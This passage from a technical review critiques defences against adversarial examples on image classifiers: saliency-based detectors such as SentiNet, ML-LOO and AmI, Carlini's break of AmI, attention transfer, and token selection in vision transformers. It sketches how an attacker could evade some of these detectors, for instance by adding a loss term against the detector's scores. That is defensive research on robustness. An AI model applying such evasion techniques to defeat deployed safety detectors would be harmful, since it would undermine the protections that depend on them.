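Chou and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They could give an image's Grad-CAM map almost any shape by perturbing the whole image, but an attacker with a patch controls only a small area. When they confined the perturbation to one corner and tried to create heat in the opposite corner, the heat stayed near the perturbation. They then optimised patches to produce the target label and reduce the Grad-CAM heat. At the best balance between the two goals, about 10% of images met both. They concluded that hiding a patch from Grad-CAM makes it much less effective.

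The universal patches of Subramanya and colleagues, also from 2018, contradict this. For all but one class, they usually produced the target label while hardly showing on the map. The two studies used different networks and different criteria for a hidden patch, but their different losses probably explain much of the disagreement. Chou and colleagues minimised the heat itself. In many networks the heat for a class is closely tied to its score, so this works directly against the target label. Subramanya and colleagues minimised the patch's share of the heat, which an attacker can also reduce by raising the heat elsewhere.

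A patch hidden this way would probably evade SentiNet. Either the mask would miss the patch, or the heat would be spread so evenly that the mask covered most of the picture, and the noise test would then make the patch look harmless. Running the hidden patches through SentiNet would show whether this happens.

Chou and colleagues found one attack that got past SentiNet. Partly transparent patches with a size ratio above 0.35 fell below the detection threshold and still changed the label about 90% of the time. They regard such large patches as a limit of the method, since a large enough picture of a real toaster would also change the label. Patches built for a single image, such as IAP's, are also outside the method's scope, because they may have no effect on the images SentiNet pastes them onto. Chou and colleagues only argue that attacking the segmentation step would be difficult.

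### Detectors that look for unusual scores

SentiNet needs a region to copy, so it can't handle a perturbation spread over the whole image. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, look instead at how widely the values in a saliency map vary. Their map sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c,$$

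where $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$. They then take the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these values. If the middle half of the values run from −0.001 to 0.001, the range is 0.002. For an adversarial image they might run from −0.02 to 0.02, giving 0.04. Most of the adversarial images that Yang and colleagues examined had a larger range than ordinary images, so a simple threshold separated many of them.

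The detector doesn't test for attention distraction, because its result doesn't depend on whether the heat is on the dog or the sky. Shuffling a map's values to random positions would leave the interquartile range unchanged. The detector more likely works because many attacks stop just after the label changes, where small changes to the image still have a large effect on the probabilities. Its main weakness fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold does poorly on adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence.

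Their remedy, ML-LOO, also measures how removing each pixel affects neurons in the middle layers, where they expect signs of uncertainty to remain. A logistic regression combines the interquartile ranges of these effects across many neurons to decide whether an image is adversarial. They trained it on 1,000 adversarial images and the originals, and report that it matched or beat earlier detectors on digits and small photographs, including for attacks not used in training.

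A detector that catches unfamiliar attacks may still miss one designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues criticise a rival method because an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector's extra neural network at the same time. The same could happen to ML-LOO. Its scores are differences between network outputs, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects them and add a term to the loss that penalises a wide range of scores. Computing all the scores would be slow, but the attacker could compute them for a random sample of pixels.

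Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, train a neural network to recognise adversarial images from SHAP values. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide a model's output among the parts that contributed to it. Here those parts are the neurons in the last layer before the output, and each neuron gets one value per class. Together these values form the image's "signature".

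In one example, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. The car's signature had lost three of the five rows typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. The signature can't show where in the picture the evidence came from, because its neurons don't correspond to places in the picture.

It may not even show much that the neurons' activations don't. For a linear output layer, with class scores taken before the softmax, the SHAP value of neuron $i$ for class $j$ is

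$$\phi_{ij} = w_{ij}(a_i - \bar{a}_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar{a}_i$ its average over reference images, and $w_{ij}$ its weight for the class. A neuron with activation 3, average 1 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.0. The weights and averages are the same for every image, so a detector trained directly on the activations has access to the same information. The explanation may make the pattern easier to learn, but it adds no new evidence of an attack.

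Fidel and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of about 97%, meaning the detector has about a 97% chance of giving a random adversarial image a higher score than a random ordinary one. They generated the adversarial images by attacking the classifier with many methods and settings, which tests whether the detector generalises. But the attacks did not target the signature the detector uses, so this result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who did.

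### A detector that flagged more clean images than attacks

The detector AmI, from *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), was designed for face recognition. It is based on the assumption that a correct prediction should depend on features people understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths. For each feature, the method finds "witness" neurons. For the nose, these are the neurons whose activations change when the nose in a photograph is swapped for another person's, and stay the same when the original nose is put into other photographs.

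AmI then runs a second copy of the network with the witnesses strengthened and other neurons weakened. If the two networks identify different people in the photograph, AmI flags the image as adversarial. Reported detection rates were 85% to 98% for the attacks that others later re-tested.

Carlini (2019) broke the AmI detector in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* by optimizing only against the original network. He built high-confidence adversarial images with a random wrong person as the target, then checked whether AmI's second network made the same mistake. If it didn't, he tried again. This eventually worked for every image, with a perturbation limit of only 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels). AmI caught 0% of the final adversarial images, with a false-alarm rate of 9.9%.

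The 0% figure applies to an attacker who can keep trying, and the median number of attempts was 25. If each attempt had the same chance of success, about 3% would succeed, so AmI must have rejected most of the images it was shown. That might hinder someone with only one attempt, but it does little to stop an attacker who has a copy of the detector and can test images in private. Carlini expected an attack aimed at AmI to be much more efficient.

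Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, dispute this result. They found that AmI depends heavily on a setting, $\beta$, that controls how much the witnesses are strengthened. A witness with value $v$ becomes

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \left(1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values and $\min$ is presumably the smallest of them. For a witness two standard deviations above the minimum, the default $\beta$ of 60 raises the value by 18%, and a $\beta$ of 5 raises it by 48%. With the default, Ma and colleagues reproduced Carlini's result. With $\beta$ at 5, AmI flagged all four of the images that had evaded it.

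This doesn't fix the detector. To match the published detection rates, Ma and colleagues had to choose a different $\beta$ for almost every attack. Detecting one patch attack required 8 (with the default, AmI caught 19% instead of 97%), the fast gradient sign method required 12, and an attack using printed glasses required 19 or 16.5, depending on the version. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming. Carlini's images were also built to pass with one setting, and there is no evidence that an attacker couldn't repeat the search with another.

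*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports results for the detector at the lower setting, $\beta = 5$, on 6,705 images produced by the Carlini and Wagner attack. The detector flagged all 1,320 images that the original network misclassified, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that it still classified correctly. Because the detector flagged nearly every image, catching all the misclassified ones is weak evidence that it can distinguish them from the rest.

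Ma and Ye count the correctly labelled images as benign, but these are failed attacks, not untouched photographs. The false-alarm rate on ordinary faces, which is needed to judge this setting, might therefore be different. The attack also failed on 80% of the images, which is surprising for a method that usually succeeds almost every time. Ma and Ye also found that results changed with the operating system and the software used to run the network, which would be a serious practical problem even without an attacker.

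### Making the maps harder to fake

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ADV², proposed two countermeasures, one of which is to combine several interpreters. They recognise, however, that an attacker could target all the interpreters at once. The defender would also have to decide how much disagreement between maps is suspicious, since different types of map often disagree on ordinary photographs.

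Their other proposal, adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), retrains the interpreter. It suits an interpreter such as RTS, which is itself a trained network. For each training image $x$, the defender uses ADV² to make an adversarial version $A(x)$ whose map looks like the original's. Training then adds the loss

$$\ell_{\text{aid}}(x) = -\|g(x) - g(A(x))\|_1,$$

where $g$ is the interpreter. Making this loss small means making the two maps differ as much as possible, so the interpreter learns to react when an attack changes the label.

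AID retrains the interpreter so that its maps reveal the attack, but it does not make the classifier harder to fool. The decisive test is a new ADV² attack on the retrained interpreter, with no limit on the number of steps. An interpreter that learns to spot one version of ADV² may have learned only patterns specific to that version, not a general link between the map and the label. Zhang and colleagues report that the retrained RTS reacted much more strongly than the original when noise changed the classifier's predictions, which is some evidence of a more general link.

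### Training a network to keep its map steady

If moving the map caused the wrong label, a network whose map stays on the object should be harder to fool. AID makes an interpreter's maps change more under attack, while Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, train the classifier so that its maps change less. They begin with an ordinary network, the teacher, and use its Grad-CAM map for the correct label as a guide. The student starts from the same weights and trains on both original images $x$ and adversarial images $x_{\text{adv}}$. With $A_T$ and $A_S$ for the true-class maps of the teacher and the student, the attention loss is

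$$L_{\text{at}} = \|A_T(x) - A_S(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2 + \|A_T(x) - A_S(x)\|_2.$$

If the teacher's map has the values 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in three regions, and the student's map of the adversarial image has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the first part of the loss is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.85$. If the student's map instead has 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the heat has halved without moving, but this part of the loss is still 0.41. The loss therefore penalises weaker evidence for the correct label as well as distraction.

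The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{at}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{lp}},$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss on original and adversarial images. The last term, called logit pairing, penalises differences between the student's class scores for the two versions of an image. Li and colleagues tested the result with full access to the network and a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

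| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, one step | CIFAR-100, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.9% | 61.1% | 29.2% | 24.1% |
| The same with logit pairing | 86.5% | 46.3% | 66.0% | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Attention transfer | 91.9% | 63.8% | 76.2% | 62.7% | 28.7% |

Attention transfer includes logit pairing, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. The gain under 20-step PGD is 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues took the rival methods' CIFAR-10 results from earlier papers where they could, but trained the rivals themselves on CIFAR-100. Differences in training may therefore explain part of the larger gain on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also suggest that the gain on CIFAR-100 is smaller because they did not tune their settings for that dataset.

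The one-step result is also suspicious. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls from 62.7% under a one-step attack to 28.7% under a 20-step attack, while with ordinary adversarial training it falls only from 29.2% to 24.1%. A drop that large suggests that the gradient at the original image doesn't reliably indicate where the errors are. Some defences appear robust only because they make gradients less useful to the attacker, and an attack that searches differently still finds many adversarial images.

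Li and colleagues checked for this problem by plotting how the loss changes around two test images. The loss changed much more smoothly after training, but two images are too few to rule the problem out for the whole test set. They also increased PGD to 100 steps, and their network still outperformed ordinary adversarial training. They left attacks that work without gradients to future work, so the 63.8% may be too high.

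Their study also doesn't isolate the effect of attention very well. They removed parts of the loss and compared the resulting maps, but didn't report accuracies for these versions. A network trained to produce steady maps will have steadier maps, so the comparison doesn't show that the maps caused the improvement. The defence in "Attention, Please!", which also steadies the maps, improved only a little on adversarial training. That result and the small gain on CIFAR-100 make a modest benefit more plausible than a large one.

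### Letting the network skip parts of the image

A vision transformer can also restrict its attention to selected patches. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents FDT, a network loosely based on human eyesight, which is sharp only where the eyes are pointing. The network first combines each token with information from its surroundings at three scales. A small layer then selects the tokens that the current block of layers will process, and the rest skip the block unchanged. During training, a penalty keeps the share of selected tokens close to a chosen budget, such as 50%.

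A token that skips a block has no key in that block, so it can't draw attention away from the object there. This could help against patches that work by attracting attention, if the network doesn't select the patch. But the selection depends on the image, so an attacker could try to make the network select the patch and skip the object.

Akkaya and colleagues tested FDT with perturbations of the whole image, using 100 ImageNet classes. They compared it with DeiT-S, a standard transformer of about the same size, and trained neither network on adversarial images. All the attacks in the table have a limit of 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

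| Attack | DeiT-S | FDT, 100% budget | FDT, 50% budget | FDT, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 84.5% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| One step, random start | 21.9% | 34.7% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 6.5% | 11.8% | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| APGD, 10 steps | 8.9% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| BIM with momentum, 10 steps | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% |

Averaged over 12 attacks and random noise, accuracy was 26.3% for DeiT-S, 33.3% for FDT with a 50% budget, and 32.5% for FDT with a 100% budget, which selects every token. Most of the average gain at 50% therefore comes from combining information at several scales rather than from leaving tokens out. Selection matters more against BIM and APGD, and it seems to matter a great deal at the 20% budget.

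In the 20% results, though, one step reduced accuracy to 32.0%, while ten steps of BIM left it at 41.5%. This is a warning sign, because more steps with the same limit should make an attack stronger, as they do on DeiT-S. Adding momentum brought accuracy down to 16.6%, so BIM and APGD had failed to find many adversarial images.

The way FDT selects tokens probably explains this. It makes a hard decision to keep or drop each token, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the selection unchanged, and the gradient gives the attacker no information about how to change it. Akkaya and colleagues train FDT with a smooth approximation that does provide this information, but they ran every attack on the version with hard decisions. An attacker who knew the design could use the hard decisions to compute the label and the smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

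Even without such an attack, accuracy at the 50% budget fell to 3.1% under the momentum attack, so the 50% network has almost no protection. The 20% network does better, but it is 5.5 points less accurate than DeiT-S on ordinary images, and the comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained transformer. Adding such a transformer, and attacking FDT through its smooth approximation, would show whether selecting tokens makes the network more robust or mainly makes it harder to attack with standard tools.
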